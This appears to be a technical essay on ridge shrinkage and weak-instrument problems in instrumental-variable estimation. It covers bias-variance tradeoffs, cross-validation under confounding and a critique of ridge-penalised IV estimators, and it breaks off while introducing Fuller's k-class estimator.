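# Ridge shrinkage under weak identification, and whether it carries over to measuring AI systems

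## Instrumental variables and why weak instruments give unstable estimates

An instrumental-variable estimate measures the effect of a cause by dividing one noisy quantity by another, so when the divisor is close to zero, the estimate varies widely from sample to sample. A ridge penalty, which shrinks parameter estimates toward zero, reduces this variation but adds a systematic error. When does the benefit outweigh the added error, and does the same reasoning hold for estimates of AI systems' capabilities and risks when those estimates rest on few tests, weak proxies or confounded data?

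An estimator is a rule that turns a sample into a guess at an unknown number. The guesses vary across samples from the same population. The bias is the difference between the average guess and the true value, and the variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own average. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared distance of the guesses from the true value, which equals the variance plus the square of the bias. So an estimator with a bias of 1 and a variance of 4 has an MSE of 5, which is lower than the MSE of 9 for an unbiased estimator with a variance of 9.

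Economists who want to know how much a year of schooling adds to earnings cannot rely on comparing people with more and less schooling, because ability or family background may raise both schooling and earnings. An unobserved factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome is called a confounder. Ordinary least squares (OLS), the standard way to fit a line through data, gives a slope that mixes the confounder's effect with that of schooling. More data of the same kind would make the slope more precise but would not remove the confounder's effect.

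One way around this is to use an instrument, a variable that shifts the cause and has no other connection with the outcome. In 1991 the economists Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger used American men's quarter of birth as an instrument for schooling. As Staiger and Stock (1997) explain in *Instrumental Variables Regression with Weak Instruments*, date of birth is arguably random, but it affects how long a person stays in school because of school-entry ages and compulsory-schooling laws.

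### The model and its two conditions

With every variable measured as a deviation from its average, the model has two equations:

Y = βD + ε

D = πZ + η

Y is the outcome (earnings), D the supposed cause (schooling) and Z the instrument (quarter of birth). β is the effect of D on Y, which the researcher wants to estimate. ε contains every other influence on Y, and η every other influence on D. A confounder is part of both ε and η and makes them correlate. Their correlation, ρ, is the degree of endogeneity. OLS converges to β + Cov(D,ε)/Var(D), which differs from β whenever ρ is not zero.

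The instrument has to meet two conditions. Relevance means that π is not zero, which we can test by regressing D on Z. Exogeneity means that Cov(Z,ε) = 0, so Z has no link to Y except through D. With a single instrument, the data generally cannot establish exogeneity because we don't observe ε, so we have to argue for it from what we know about how Z arose.

Given both conditions, β follows in two steps. Take the covariance of each side of the first equation with Z:

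Cov(Y,Z) = β Cov(D,Z) + Cov(ε,Z)

Exogeneity removes the last term, and relevance allows division by Cov(D,Z), which leaves β = Cov(Y,Z)/Cov(D,Z). The estimator replaces these covariances with their sample values, so it divides the estimated effect of Z on Y by the estimated effect of Z on D. It is the one-instrument case of two-stage least squares (2SLS), which regresses D on the instruments (the first stage) and then regresses Y on the fitted values. Angrist and Kolesár (2024), in *One instrument to rule them all*, report both effects for men born in the 1930s. Men born in the first quarter of the year had 0.106 years less schooling than the others and earned about 1.1% less per week, so the estimated return to a year of school is roughly 10%.

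### Dividing by something close to zero

Substituting the model into the sample ratio shows where the error comes from. Writing cov and var for sample values,

estimate − β = cov(Z,ε) / [π var(Z) + cov(Z,η)]

Both covariances on the right are zero in the population, but in a finite sample they take chance values of order 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, even if the instrument is perfectly exogenous. The chance term in the denominator hardly matters when π is large, but it can outweigh the signal when π is small.

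With n = 1,000, π = 0.02, and Z and η each having variance 1, the denominator has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of about 0.032, so it is negative in roughly a quarter of samples. If the numerator, cov(Y,Z), is 0.03, then denominators of 0.05, 0.01 and −0.01, all ordinary draws, give estimates of 0.6, 3 and −3. *Ridge regularization for Mean Squared Error Reduction in Regression with Weak Instruments* (Rajkumar, 2019) calls this "a division-by-zero problem", and *On Local Inference for Functionals of Ill-Posed Inverse Problems* (2026) also attributes the weak-instrument problem to the ratio.

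With normal errors, the estimator has no finite mean or variance. For small h, the share of samples whose denominator lies between h/2 and h is proportional to h, and their estimates are of the order of 1/h, so together they add a roughly constant amount to the average absolute estimate. Each time h is halved, the next band adds about the same amount, and there are infinitely many bands on the way down to zero, so the sum diverges. Squared estimates diverge faster, so the MSE is also infinite. The median and other percentiles do exist, which is why researchers studying the one-instrument case usually refer to median bias.

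An infinite MSE can matter little in practice. Keane and Neal (2021) point out in *A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments* that, with a strong instrument, near-zero denominators are so improbable that the missing mean is only of academic interest. The practical risk depends on how many standard errors separate the denominator from zero.

### How strong is strong, and why sample size alone does not settle it

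The concentration parameter measures exactly that distance, squared:

C = n π² Var(Z) / Var(η)

In the example above, C is 0.4. Researchers cannot observe C, but they can roughly gauge it with the first-stage F-statistic, the usual test of whether the instrument predicts D. F has the same formula as C, with estimates in place of π and the variances. With one instrument, its expected value is C + 1. It does not become a more accurate gauge as the sample grows. According to Keane and Neal, a researcher who wants 95% confidence that C is at least 10 needs an observed F of 23.1.

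Conventional large-sample theory holds π fixed while n increases. C then goes to infinity and every relevant instrument ends up strong, which is little comfort to somebody holding a dataset with an F of 3. Staiger and Stock therefore let the first stage fade as the sample grows:

π = c/√n

Now C equals c² Var(Z)/Var(η), and n has dropped out. Signal and noise in the denominator shrink at the same rate, the two factors of √n in the ratio cancel, and the estimate is as spread out at a million observations as at a thousand. (In the limit it is a ratio of two correlated normal variables. Rajkumar's theorem names this a Cauchy distribution, a bell shape with tails so heavy that averaging any number of draws gains no precision; strictly, that holds only at c = 0, up to a shift and a change of scale, though the tails are similarly heavy for other values of c.)

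The assumption that instruments weaken as the sample grows is a device for approximating how estimators behave in one fixed sample with a low first-stage F, not a description of real instruments. In Staiger and Stock's simulations, the approximation was accurate with as few as 10 to 20 observations per instrument. *Theory of Weak Identification in Semiparametric Models* (2019) proves that no estimator, penalised or not, is consistent for a parameter identified this weakly, meaning that none converges to the true value as n grows.

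### The pull towards OLS

Adding more instruments, a natural response to a weak one, reduces the scatter of the estimates, since 2SLS has a finite mean once there are at least two instruments. But it also moves the estimates towards the OLS estimate that the instruments were meant to avoid.

With K instruments the first stage fits D on all of them at once. Measured in units of Var(η), the fit captures a real signal of size C and, on average, one unit of chance agreement with η for every instrument. The chance part carries the confounder with it. A share of about K/(C + K) of the variation in the fitted values is therefore contaminated, and 2SLS takes over about that share of the OLS bias:

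bias of 2SLS / bias of OLS ≈ 1 / (1 + C/K)

Staiger and Stock found that this formula is off by no more than 0.07 with five or more instruments. It is less accurate with fewer. Harding, Hausman and Palmer (2015), in *Finite Sample Bias Corrected IV Estimation for Weak and Many Instruments*, give the exact fraction for two instruments as exp(−C/2), which is 37% at C = 2, compared with 50% from the approximation. They also show that at any given C the bias rises with each added instrument, up to the bias OLS would have if the instruments were useless.

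In Staiger and Stock's reanalysis of data on 329,509 men, three quarter-of-birth indicators gave an F of 30.5. Interacting them with year of birth produced 30 instruments and an F of 4.7, and adding interactions with state of birth produced 178 instruments and an F of 1.9. With 178 instruments, Staiger and Stock estimated that the bias of 2SLS could be as much as 67% of the OLS bias, and that the true coverage of its nominal 95% confidence intervals could be as low as 1%. Angrist and Kolesár recount that in 1995 John Bound, David Jaeger and Regina Baker replaced the real quarters of birth with randomly drawn ones, and 2SLS gave estimates and standard errors much like the originals.

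With a single, wholly irrelevant instrument, the median bias of 2SLS equals the OLS bias, but it shrinks quickly as the instrument gets stronger. At C = 2.3, Keane and Neal found a median bias below 15% of the OLS bias unless ρ was very small. The main problem with a single weak instrument at that strength is that the estimates vary widely, whereas with many weak instruments it is that the estimate looks precise but is biased.

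### Weak, absent and invalid

Weak instruments are one case of weak identification. *A Survey of Weak Instruments and Weak Identification* (Stock, Wright and Yogo) covers weak identification in a much wider class of models. Two other failures are easy to confuse with weak identification. Suppose a government sends a random half of the unemployed a letter inviting them to a training course, and researchers use the letter as an instrument for attendance to estimate the course's effect on income.

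- **Weak identification.** The letter raises attendance from 20% to 21%. With 2,000 people C is about 0.3, and in some 29% of samples the people who got the letter will appear to attend less often. With 200,000 people C is about 31 and the estimate becomes usable. The information was there all along, buried in noise.
- **Non-identification.** The post office loses the letters. Attendance and income are the same in both groups, and the equation for β reads 0 = β × 0. A course worth nothing and a course worth €10,000 predict exactly the same data, so a larger sample cannot separate them.
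- **An invalid instrument.** The letter raises attendance by ten percentage points, and the course is worth €1,000. But the letter also mentions a tax credit, which adds €50 to the average recipient's income. The two groups then differ by €100 + €50, and dividing by 0.1 gives €1,500. Relevance is fine here, and a larger sample only tightens the estimate around €1,500.

A significant first stage is evidence only against non-identification. In a very large sample, a tiny π can pass a 5% test while C remains small. Andrews, Stock and Sun note in *Weak Instruments in IV Regression* that conventional inference is unreliable when π is zero or close to it. Researchers have therefore looked for a stricter threshold.

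### The rule of ten and its limits

A widely used rule from Staiger and Stock treats an instrument as strong if the first-stage F exceeds 10. According to *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* (2025), passing this threshold with one instrument is usually taken to mean that the bias is at most 10% of the OLS bias and that 95% confidence intervals cover the truth at least 85% of the time. The bias claim cannot be strictly true for a single instrument, because the estimator has no mean. It holds roughly for 3 to 30 instruments, where Andrews and colleagues report that the required F ranges from 9 to 11.52. Limiting false rejections in a nominal 5% test to 15% requires a much larger F as instruments are added, rising from 8.96 with one instrument to 44.78 with thirty.

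Keane and Neal object that these guarantees cover how often a test errs but not in which direction. Suppose the confounder biases OLS upwards and Z happens to correlate positively with ε in a sample. The numerator of the error rises, so the estimate moves towards OLS. The denominator also rises, because η shares a component with ε, and this reduces the reported standard error. The estimates that move furthest towards OLS therefore appear the most precise.

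Their simulations, with 10,000 artificial datasets for each setting, show how this affects a 5% test. The table gives the chance of detecting a real effect of 0.3 in either direction when ρ = 0.5 and OLS is biased upwards.

| C | F needed for 95% confidence in that C | Detects β = 0.3 | Detects β = −0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.3 | 10.0 | 13.0% | 0.2% |
| 5.78 | 16.4 | 18.8% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 23.1 | 23.7% | 2.3% |
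| 73.75 | 104.7 | 67.8% | 78.0% |

At the conventional F threshold, a harmful effect is almost undetectable. Even at an F of 105, which is high enough for two-sided tests to have the right error rate, 93% of false rejections were on the positive side when ρ = 0.8 and there was no true effect. One-sided tests reached the right error rate only at a C of about 10,000. Keane and Neal recommend the Anderson–Rubin test, which stays valid however weak the instrument is. For studies of the returns to education, they also recommend an F of at least 50.

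Angrist and Kolesár are less worried about weak instruments when there is only one. They calculate that a nominal 5% test rejects a true hypothesis less than 10% of the time at any instrument strength, provided ρ is below 0.76 in absolute value, and in three well-known applications they found no estimate of ρ above 0.47. Standard errors grow as the instrument weakens, so the intervals are wide but their coverage mostly stays close to the stated rate. This doesn't really contradict Keane and Neal, who also find low false-rejection rates at moderate ρ. Their concern is how much a significant result is worth, and an estimate can be nearly useless even when its interval has accurate coverage.

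Angrist and Kolesár also warn against keeping only results whose F-statistic exceeds a threshold, because this selection adds to the bias and makes the usual confidence intervals misleading. Samples that pass by luck are those in which chance correlation has inflated the first stage. Andrews and colleagues collected 230 specifications from 17 papers in the *American Economic Review* and found many reported F-statistics just above 10, which suggests that authors or editors had dropped results with lower values. When they simulated this selection, the false-rejection rate of a nominal 5% test exceeded 70% in the worst case.

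2SLS can be less accurate than OLS even though it targets the right quantity. In the *Annual Review of Economics* version of their guide, Keane and Neal (2024) show that when F is between 10 and 20, the OLS estimate has a high probability of being closer to the truth than the 2SLS estimate, despite confounding.

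## What a ridge penalty does to an estimate

A ridge penalty adds some bias to an estimate in order to reduce its variance. The same tradeoff can make OLS more accurate than 2SLS. The arithmetic is easiest to follow with a single unknown number.

### One number and one target

Suppose x is an unbiased estimate of an unknown number θ, with variance v. Instead of reporting x, a researcher picks a value m, the shrinkage target, and keeps only a fraction c of the distance between x and m:

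shrunk estimate = m + c(x − m)

With a ridge penalty, the estimate is the value of b that minimises (x − b)² + λ(b − m)², which is the shrunk estimate with c = 1/(1 + λ). When λ = 0 the estimate stays at x, and when λ is very large it is practically m, whatever the data.

The error of the shrunk estimate is c(x − θ) − (1 − c)(θ − m). The first term is the original error scaled down, which averages zero, and the second is a constant bias. So

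MSE = c²v + (1 − c)²(θ − m)²

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives the best fraction to keep:

best c = (θ − m)² / [(θ − m)² + v]

The MSE is then v times the best c, which is always less than v. The table shows the MSE for v = 4 and a target of zero. Without shrinkage it would be 4 in every row.

| True θ | MSE, keeping 90% | MSE, keeping 50% | Best c | MSE at best c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
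| 0 | 3.24 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.25 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 3.28 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 3.60 | 10.00 | 0.90 | 3.60 |
| 10 | 4.24 | 26.00 | 0.96 | 3.85 |

Keeping half of the estimate's distance from the target (c = 0.5) cuts the MSE by three quarters if the target is exactly right, but multiplies it by 6.5 if the truth is 10. Shrinkage lowers the MSE when (θ − m)² is less than v(1 + c)/(1 − c), so the target has to be within 1.7 standard errors of the truth for c = 0.5, and within 4.4 for c = 0.9. Light shrinkage therefore helps over a wider range of targets, but keeping 90% of the distance can cut the MSE by at most 19%.

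The trouble is that the best c depends on θ, the number we are trying to estimate. Using x in place of θ doesn't solve this, because (x − m)² exceeds (θ − m)² by v on average, so the researcher would tend to shrink too little. (With three or more unknown numbers, the James–Stein estimator sets the amount of shrinkage from the data and has a lower total MSE whatever the true values, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes.)

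### Several coefficients at once

Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, were concerned with regressors so closely correlated that OLS coefficients came out far too large or with the wrong sign. The setting is ordinary regression, without instruments:

Y = Xβ + ε

X has a row for each observation and a column for each regressor, and β is now a list of coefficients. The errors ε have variance σ² and no relation to X, so there is no confounding yet. OLS gives (X′X)⁻¹X′Y. Ridge regression minimises the sum of squared residuals plus λ times the sum of squared coefficients, and the solution is

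(X′X + λI)⁻¹X′Y

where I is the identity matrix, so the penalty simply adds λ to each diagonal entry of X′X.

Each eigenvector of X′X is a direction in the space of coefficients, and its eigenvalue d measures how much the data vary along that direction. The OLS estimate of the component of β along it has variance σ²/d. Ridge multiplies that estimate by c = d/(d + λ), as in the one-number case with a target of zero. It therefore barely changes the well-measured components, where d is much larger than λ, and shrinks the poorly measured ones, where d is much smaller than λ, almost to zero.

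Suppose two regressors have a correlation of 0.99 and are scaled so that X′X has ones on its diagonal, and let σ² = 1. X′X has an eigenvalue of 1.99 in the direction where both coefficients rise together and 0.01 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. The total variance of OLS is about 100.5, of which 100 comes from the difference between the two coefficients. A ridge penalty of λ = 0.1 keeps 95% of the estimated sum and 9% of the estimated difference. If the true coefficients are 3 and 1, the penalty reduces the total MSE from 100.5 to about 3. If they are 20 and −16, which have the same sum, it increases the MSE to about 537.

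Hoerl and Kennard proved that, whatever the true coefficients, some positive λ gives a lower total MSE than OLS. Their proof compares slopes at λ = 0, where the variance is falling at a rate of 2σ² times the sum of 1/d² and the squared bias has a slope of zero. A small enough increase in λ therefore reduces the variance while adding almost no bias. They also showed that any positive λ below σ²/α² gives a lower MSE than OLS, where α is the largest component of β along any eigenvector. That limit is 0.125 for coefficients of 3 and 1, but only about 0.0015 for 20 and −16, where a λ of that size brings the MSE no lower than 87.

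The theorem shows that a helpful λ exists but doesn't identify it. The best penalty along each eigenvector is σ²/α², where α is specific to that direction and unknown. Hoerl and Kennard acknowledged that choosing λ seems to require an upper bound on the size of the coefficients. They answered that coefficients are never infinite in practice and that any dataset implies some limits on their plausible values, but conceded that these limits are hard to state. They recommended plotting the coefficients against λ and picking a value at which they are stable and have plausible signs, without a much worse fit. Jensen and Ramirez (2008), in *Anomalies in the Foundations of Ridge Regression*, object that a λ picked in practice need not reduce the MSE.

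Ridge can improve an estimate most when the regressors are highly correlated. In *Essays on Model Uncertainty and Model Averaging*, Skolkova (2023) combined predictions from two regression models and found that replacing OLS with ridge gave a larger proportional reduction in MSE when the predictors were more correlated.

### The penalty as a prior

Ridge also has a Bayesian reading. Suppose that before seeing the data a researcher's beliefs about θ follow a normal distribution centred on m with variance τ², and that x has normal errors. The average of the updated beliefs is then

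m + [τ²/(τ² + v)](x − m)

This is the shrunk estimate, with τ² replacing (θ − m)² in the formula for the best c. Hastie (2020) shows in *Ridge Regularization* that the corresponding penalty in regression is λ = σ²/τ². A larger λ means a narrower prior, as *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (2026) also notes.

In the example with two regressors, a λ of 0.1 is equivalent to a prior centered on zero with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Coefficients of 3 and 1 are typical under that prior, but 20 and −16 are both more than five standard deviations from zero, which is why shrinkage made those estimates so much worse. If the true values were drawn from the prior, this amount of shrinkage would give the lowest possible MSE on average, though not necessarily for any particular true value.

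OLS can produce the same estimate without a prior if we add artificial data. Hastie points out that OLS reproduces the ridge estimate exactly when we add one observation for each regressor, with that regressor set to √λ and the other regressors and the outcome set to zero.

Shrinking towards zero is only a convention. Someone estimating the return to schooling might instead shrink towards the average of earlier studies, by penalising the squared distance from that average. The amount of shrinkage also depends on the units. Measuring schooling in months rather than years makes its coefficient twelve times smaller, so the same λ penalises it far less. Researchers therefore usually standardise regressors before applying ridge.

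### Cross-validation and what it optimises

Most analysts choose λ by cross-validation. They split the data into K parts, fit the model with a given λ on all parts but one, and measure the squared prediction error on the remaining part. They repeat this for each part and choose the λ with the lowest average error. Hastie shows that if each part is a single observation, one fit per λ is enough, because simply rescaling the ordinary residuals gives all the left-out errors. *Bayes beats Cross Validation* (2023) reports that in large samples this leave-one-out method finds the λ that predicts best, unless the number of regressors is close to the number of observations.

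But the λ that predicts best can be a poor choice for estimating coefficients. The squared prediction error on the sample's own regressors weights the squared error along each eigenvector by d. In the example with a correlation of 0.99, an error of 10 in the poorly measured direction adds 1 to the total squared prediction error, while the same error in the other direction adds 199. Cross-validation gives little weight to the errors that matter most to someone who wants to know the two regressors' separate effects.

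Golub, Heath and Wahba (1979), in *Generalized Cross-Validation as a Method for Choosing a Good Ridge Parameter*, ran 16 simulations with 21 observations and 10 extremely collinear regressors. In one run, their variant of leave-one-out cross-validation chose a λ whose squared prediction error was only 10% above the lowest possible for any λ, but whose squared coefficient error was 16.7 times the lowest. Even the λ with the lowest actual prediction error had a coefficient error six times the minimum. They stress that this was a single design, picked for its severe collinearity.

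Confounding makes the mismatch worse, and a larger sample does not help. Suppose the true effect of a regressor with variance 1 is 1, but a hidden confounder raises the observed slope to 1.5. The confounder also affects the held-out data, so a slope of 1.5 predicts them best, and in a large sample cross-validation picks a λ close to zero. If the penalty is scaled per observation, ridge divides the slope by 1 + λ, so the best λ for estimating the causal effect is 0.5.

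Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, derived the general result for many uncorrelated regressors with equal variances. As data grow relative to the number of regressors, the best λ for prediction goes to zero, while the best λ for causal estimation goes to ζ/(1 − ζ). Here ζ is the confounder's contribution to the observed coefficients, which is one third in the example. If ζ is 1 or more, the best λ is infinite, which means ignoring the data and reporting zero. If ζ is negative, the confounder hides part of the effect. For example, if the true slope is 1 and the observed slope is 0.8, any positive penalty moves the estimate further from the truth.

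Finding ζ is difficult because an observed slope of 1.5 is compatible with any split between effect and confounding. In *Causal Regularization*, Janzing (2019) calls cross-validation "pointless" for this purpose and instead estimates the strength of confounding from the direction of the observed coefficients relative to the eigenvectors. The method needs many regressors and assumes that the causal effects and the confounder's influence have random, unrelated directions. Janzing asks anyone who cites it to mention how strong its assumptions are.

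Shrinkage can even create bias in a study that has measured every confounder. Hahn, Carvalho and colleagues (2016), in *Regularization and confounding in linear regression for treatment effect estimation*, simulated 1,000 datasets in which the treatment had an effect of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.7 with one control variable that also affected the outcome. They shrank the coefficients of 51 controls and left the treatment's coefficient unpenalised. Shrinking the confounder's coefficient left part of its influence unexplained, and the treatment's coefficient absorbed that part because the treatment and the confounder were correlated. The average bias was 0.048, nearly half the true effect. The MSE rose from 0.002 under OLS to 0.0053, and the share of 95% intervals containing the truth fell from 96% to 35%. The penalty was not ridge, but Hahn and colleagues report the same basic pattern with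 ridge. They largely removed the bias by also modelling how the controls predict the treatment.

### One answer where the data allow many

Now suppose the two regressors are identical and the best-fitting coefficients sum to 4. Coefficients of 4 and 0 fit as well as 2 and 2, or −100 and 104. The individual coefficients are therefore not identified, and OLS has no unique solution. X′X has an eigenvalue of zero in the direction where one coefficient rises and the other falls by the same amount.

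Ridge still returns a single answer. Its factor along that direction is 0/(0 + λ) = 0 for every positive λ, so it sets the difference between the coefficients to zero. As λ goes to zero, the estimates approach 2 and 2. The estimated difference is zero in every sample, so its sampling variance is zero, and a researcher who judged it by its stability would think it perfectly precise. All of its error is bias, so if the true coefficients are 4 and 0, the estimated difference will be wrong by 4 at any sample size.

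The even split comes entirely from the penalty. With a target of 3 and 1 instead of zero, a very small λ gives estimates of 3 and 1. Changing the units also changes the split. If the second column holds the same lengths as the first but in millimetres rather than centimetres, ridge attributes 99% of the combined effect to the second column, because a coefficient ten times smaller produces the same effect. The fit to the data is the same in each case. An eigenvalue of exactly zero stays at zero as the sample grows, but with a correlation of 0.99 the eigenvalue is small and positive and grows with the sample, so the data eventually outweigh a fixed penalty.

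Epidemiologists and demographers face this problem when they try to separate the effects of age, calendar period and birth cohort on disease or mortality, because a person's age is the current year minus the year of birth. One popular solution, the intrinsic estimator, amounts to a ridge penalty on the three sets of effects. *Age-period-cohort analysis with a constant-relative-variation constraint* shows that weighting the three sets differently in the penalty gives another published method, which divides the trend differently among age, period and cohort. *The Intrinsic Estimator, Alternative Estimates, and Predictions of Mortality Trends* calculates the constraint that the intrinsic estimator imposes and shows that it depends only on the numbers of age groups, periods and cohorts in the dataset, which are unrelated to the causes of death.

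The method is still in use. *Joinpoint regression and age-period-cohort analyses of global and Chinese acute hepatitis C*, published in 2026, describes it as giving "a unique solution" that does not depend on "arbitrary classical constraints". The solution is unique once the penalty is fixed, but the reweighted penalty also has a unique solution, and both solutions fit the incidence data equally well.

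## Ridge-penalised instrumental-variable estimation

Ridge regression stabilises coefficients that the data measure poorly. In an instrumental-variable estimate, the poorly measured quantity is the divisor, so it matters where the penalty goes. Researchers have added it to the divisor, to the causal coefficient and to the first stage. With a single instrument, only a penalty on the causal coefficient reliably stabilises the estimate.

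Below, a and b are the sample covariances cov(Y,Z) and cov(D,Z), and the 2SLS estimate is a/b. The instrument Z is valid and has variance 1.

### Adding a constant to the denominator

Rajkumar proposes adding a constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero:

estimate = a/(b + λ)

When b is positive, a positive λ also pulls the estimate towards zero. Rajkumar lets λ depend on the sample size and first takes a strong instrument, with π fixed as n grows. The estimator then converges to β as long as λ goes to zero. If λ goes to zero faster than 1/√n, the estimator has the same large-sample normal distribution as 2SLS, with variance σ²/(nπ²), where σ² is the variance of ε. If λ equals λ₀/√n for some constant λ₀, the variance stays the same but the centre of the distribution moves by −βλ₀/(π√n). Adding the square of that bias to the variance gives

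MSE ≈ (σ² + β²λ₀²)/(nπ²)

which is lowest at λ₀ = 0. So with a strong instrument, a penalty large enough to show up in this approximation only does harm. Rajkumar accepts this and bases the case for the estimator on weak instruments.

### The theorem for weak instruments

For weak instruments Rajkumar uses Staiger and Stock's device, π = c/√n, and holds λ at a constant λ₀. The paper's main theorem is that

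√n × estimate → Normal(cβ/λ₀, s²/λ₀²)

where s² is the variance of βη + ε. Rajkumar contrasts this normal limit with the Cauchy-like limit of 2SLS and concludes that the penalty "massively lowers" the MSE.

But the theorem multiplies the estimate by √n, not the estimate's error. Because √n times the estimate converges to a fixed distribution, the estimate itself goes to zero whatever β is. If Rajkumar had subtracted β before multiplying by √n, as in the theorem for 2SLS, the ridge expression would diverge too, unless β were zero.

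Suppose β = 1, c = 1 and λ = 0.1, with ε and η independent and each of variance 1. The concentration parameter C is then 1 at every sample size. The estimates centre on about 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.12 at 10,000 observations, and on 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.014 at a million. An analyst would see a precise estimate close to zero even though the true effect is 1.

The MSE therefore tends to β², the same as if we ignored the data and always reported zero. (Strictly, with normal errors the MSE is infinite at every n, because b can fall arbitrarily close to −λ. With 10,000 observations, −λ is about eleven standard errors below the mean of b, so this never happens in practice.) An MSE of β² is lower than the infinite MSE of 2SLS, but any constant guess also has a finite MSE.

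The estimate collapses because λ stays fixed while the signal in b shrinks. If λ also shrinks, as ℓ/√n for a constant ℓ, the limit is again a ratio of two normal variables, with the denominator centred on c + ℓ instead of c. This limit retains some information about β but still has heavy tails.

### The simulation

Rajkumar's simulations are modelled on Hornung's 2014 study of the Huguenots, skilled Protestant refugees who left France for Prussia in the seventeenth century. Andrews and Armstrong (2015) explain in *Unbiased Instrumental Variables Estimation Under Known First-Stage Sign* that Hornung estimated the refugees' effect on later textile productivity, using population losses from plague as an instrument for where they settled. The first-stage F-statistics in the four main specifications were 3.67, 4.79, 5.74 and 15.35.

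Rajkumar varied the first-stage coefficient from 0 to 1 and simulated 10,000 datasets of 150 observations at each value. When the coefficient was near zero, 2SLS was extremely unstable, and a moderate λ cut the MSE by about three orders of magnitude. A larger λ raised the MSE again as bias became the main source of error. A second set of simulations varied the true effect from 0 to 3.475. In some cases, a moderate λ roughly halved the MSE. Too much shrinkage was most harmful when the effect was large.

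The direction of these results is credible, but the factor of a thousand is not stable. The true MSE of 2SLS is infinite here, so its simulated value depends on the few most extreme datasets. With a very weak instrument, the average squared error typically grows in proportion to the number of datasets, so simulating 100,000 would have made 2SLS look about ten times worse. The design also favours the ridge estimator, because the first-stage coefficient is never negative, so a positive λ always moves the average denominator away from zero.

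### Three samples

The following example, which is not in Rajkumar's paper, shows what happens when b has the wrong sign. Let β = 1, π = 0.1, n = 100 and λ = 0.1, and let ε and η each have variance 1. The standard error of b is then 0.1.

| a | b | 2SLS, a/b | a/(b + 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.12 | 0.02 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.05 | −0.09 | −0.56 | 5 |

In the first sample, 2SLS gives exactly the true value and the penalty halves the estimate. In the second, b is close to zero, 2SLS gives an extreme estimate, and the penalty brings it back to the true value. In the third, 2SLS gives a moderate estimate with the wrong sign, and adding 0.1 to the denominator makes it 0.01, so the estimate rises to 5.

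Adding the constant λ moves the division by zero from b = 0 to b = −0.1. This helps because −0.1 is two standard errors below the mean of b, while zero is only one, so denominators very close to zero become about 4.5 times rarer. But the estimate still has no finite mean, and when b is below −λ/2, which happens in about 7% of samples here, a/(b + λ) is further from zero than the 2SLS estimate.

The estimator also depends on how the researcher codes the instrument. Multiplying Z by −1 changes the sign of both a and b, which leaves a/b unchanged but turns a/(b + 0.1) into −0.10/0 in the first sample. The constant must have the same sign as π, so the researcher needs to know that sign in advance. Andrews and Armstrong argue that assuming the sign is often reasonable, as with quarter of birth and schooling. It is not reasonable when the instrument is the judge assigned to a case, because nobody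 knows beforehand which judges are strict.

### Penalising the coefficient

The alternative is to penalise the coefficient itself, as in ordinary ridge regression. With one instrument, 2SLS chooses β to make (a − bβ)² zero. Adding a penalty γβ² and setting the derivative to zero gives

b(a − bβ) = γβ, so estimate = ab/(b² + γ)

This equals the 2SLS estimate multiplied by b²/(b² + γ), a fraction between 0 and 1. The estimate therefore always lies between zero and the 2SLS estimate, and recoding the instrument makes no difference. It also has a bound, which Rajkumar does not derive but which takes one line. Since (|b| − √γ)² cannot be negative, b² + γ is at least 2√γ|b|, and so

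|estimate| ≤ |a|/(2√γ)

No value of b can make the estimate arbitrarily large, and its MSE is finite because a has a finite variance. With γ = 0.01, the three samples give 0.5, 0.23 and −0.25. None of these is extreme, though the second is further from the truth than Rajkumar's estimate, which was right by luck.

Rajkumar presents a/(b + λ) as the solution to this same penalised problem. Dividing the top and bottom of ab/(b² + γ) by b gives a/(b + γ/b), so the two forms agree when γ = λb. Rajkumar states this link, apart from a scaling factor, and calls the relation one-to-one. But b varies from sample to sample, so a fixed λ corresponds to a different γ in each sample.

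When b is negative, γ is also negative, and the criterion then favours large coefficients. In the third sample, γ = −0.009 outweighs b² = 0.0081, so the criterion has no minimum, and the reported estimate of 5 maximises it. Rajkumar's own formula for several instruments avoids this problem because with one instrument it reduces to ab/(b² + γ) rather than a/(b + λ).

There is also a positive reason to hold γ constant. Suppose there is no confounding. In a sample with a given b, 2SLS is then unbiased with variance σ²/(nb²), and the best fraction to keep when shrinking towards zero is β² divided by β² plus that variance. This simplifies to

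b²/(b² + σ²/(nβ²))

so the best γ is σ²/(nβ²) in every sample, however large or small b turns out to be. In the example it is 0.01. As with ordinary ridge, the formula contains the unknown β.

Kim and Pohlmeier (2016), in *A Note on the Regularized Approach to Biased 2SLS Estimation*, connect weak instruments to Hoerl and Kennard's problem more directly. 2SLS gives the same coefficient on D as an ordinary regression of Y on D and its first-stage residual. When the instrument is weak, D and this residual are nearly identical, so the regression is severely collinear. They show that an L2 penalty suited to this setting reduces the finite-sample bias of 2SLS.

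Shrinkage can improve on 2SLS without any knowledge of β. Andrews and Mikusheva (2026), in *AI in Econometric Theory*, note that with one or two instruments any estimator with a finite variance has a lower MSE than 2SLS at every parameter value. This applies to ab/(b² + γ) but not to a/(b + λ), which has no finite variance. It is a weak standard, since a constant guess also meets it.

With three or more instruments, 2SLS has a finite MSE, so comparing estimators by MSE is more informative. Andrews and Mikusheva prove that 2SLS can still be improved for every true parameter value, by moving the estimate towards a bounded value when the observed first stage is close to zero. (The AI model GPT-6 Astra found the proof, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean accompanies it.) With three instruments, the improved estimators differ from 2SLS in at most about 8% of samples. In simulations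 based on 70 published specifications, they lowered the MSE at the estimated coefficients by less than 0.1% on average and by 3.7% at most. The improvement known to hold for every true value is therefore tiny. The much larger reductions in the ridge literature depend on the true value being reasonably close to the shrinkage target.

### Fuller's estimator and a different target

Wayne Fuller's estimator, from 1977, shrinks 2SLS towards OLS instead of zero. It belongs to a family called k-class estimators, which *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* describes as minimising

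κ × (2SLS criterion) + (1 − κ) × (OLS criterion)

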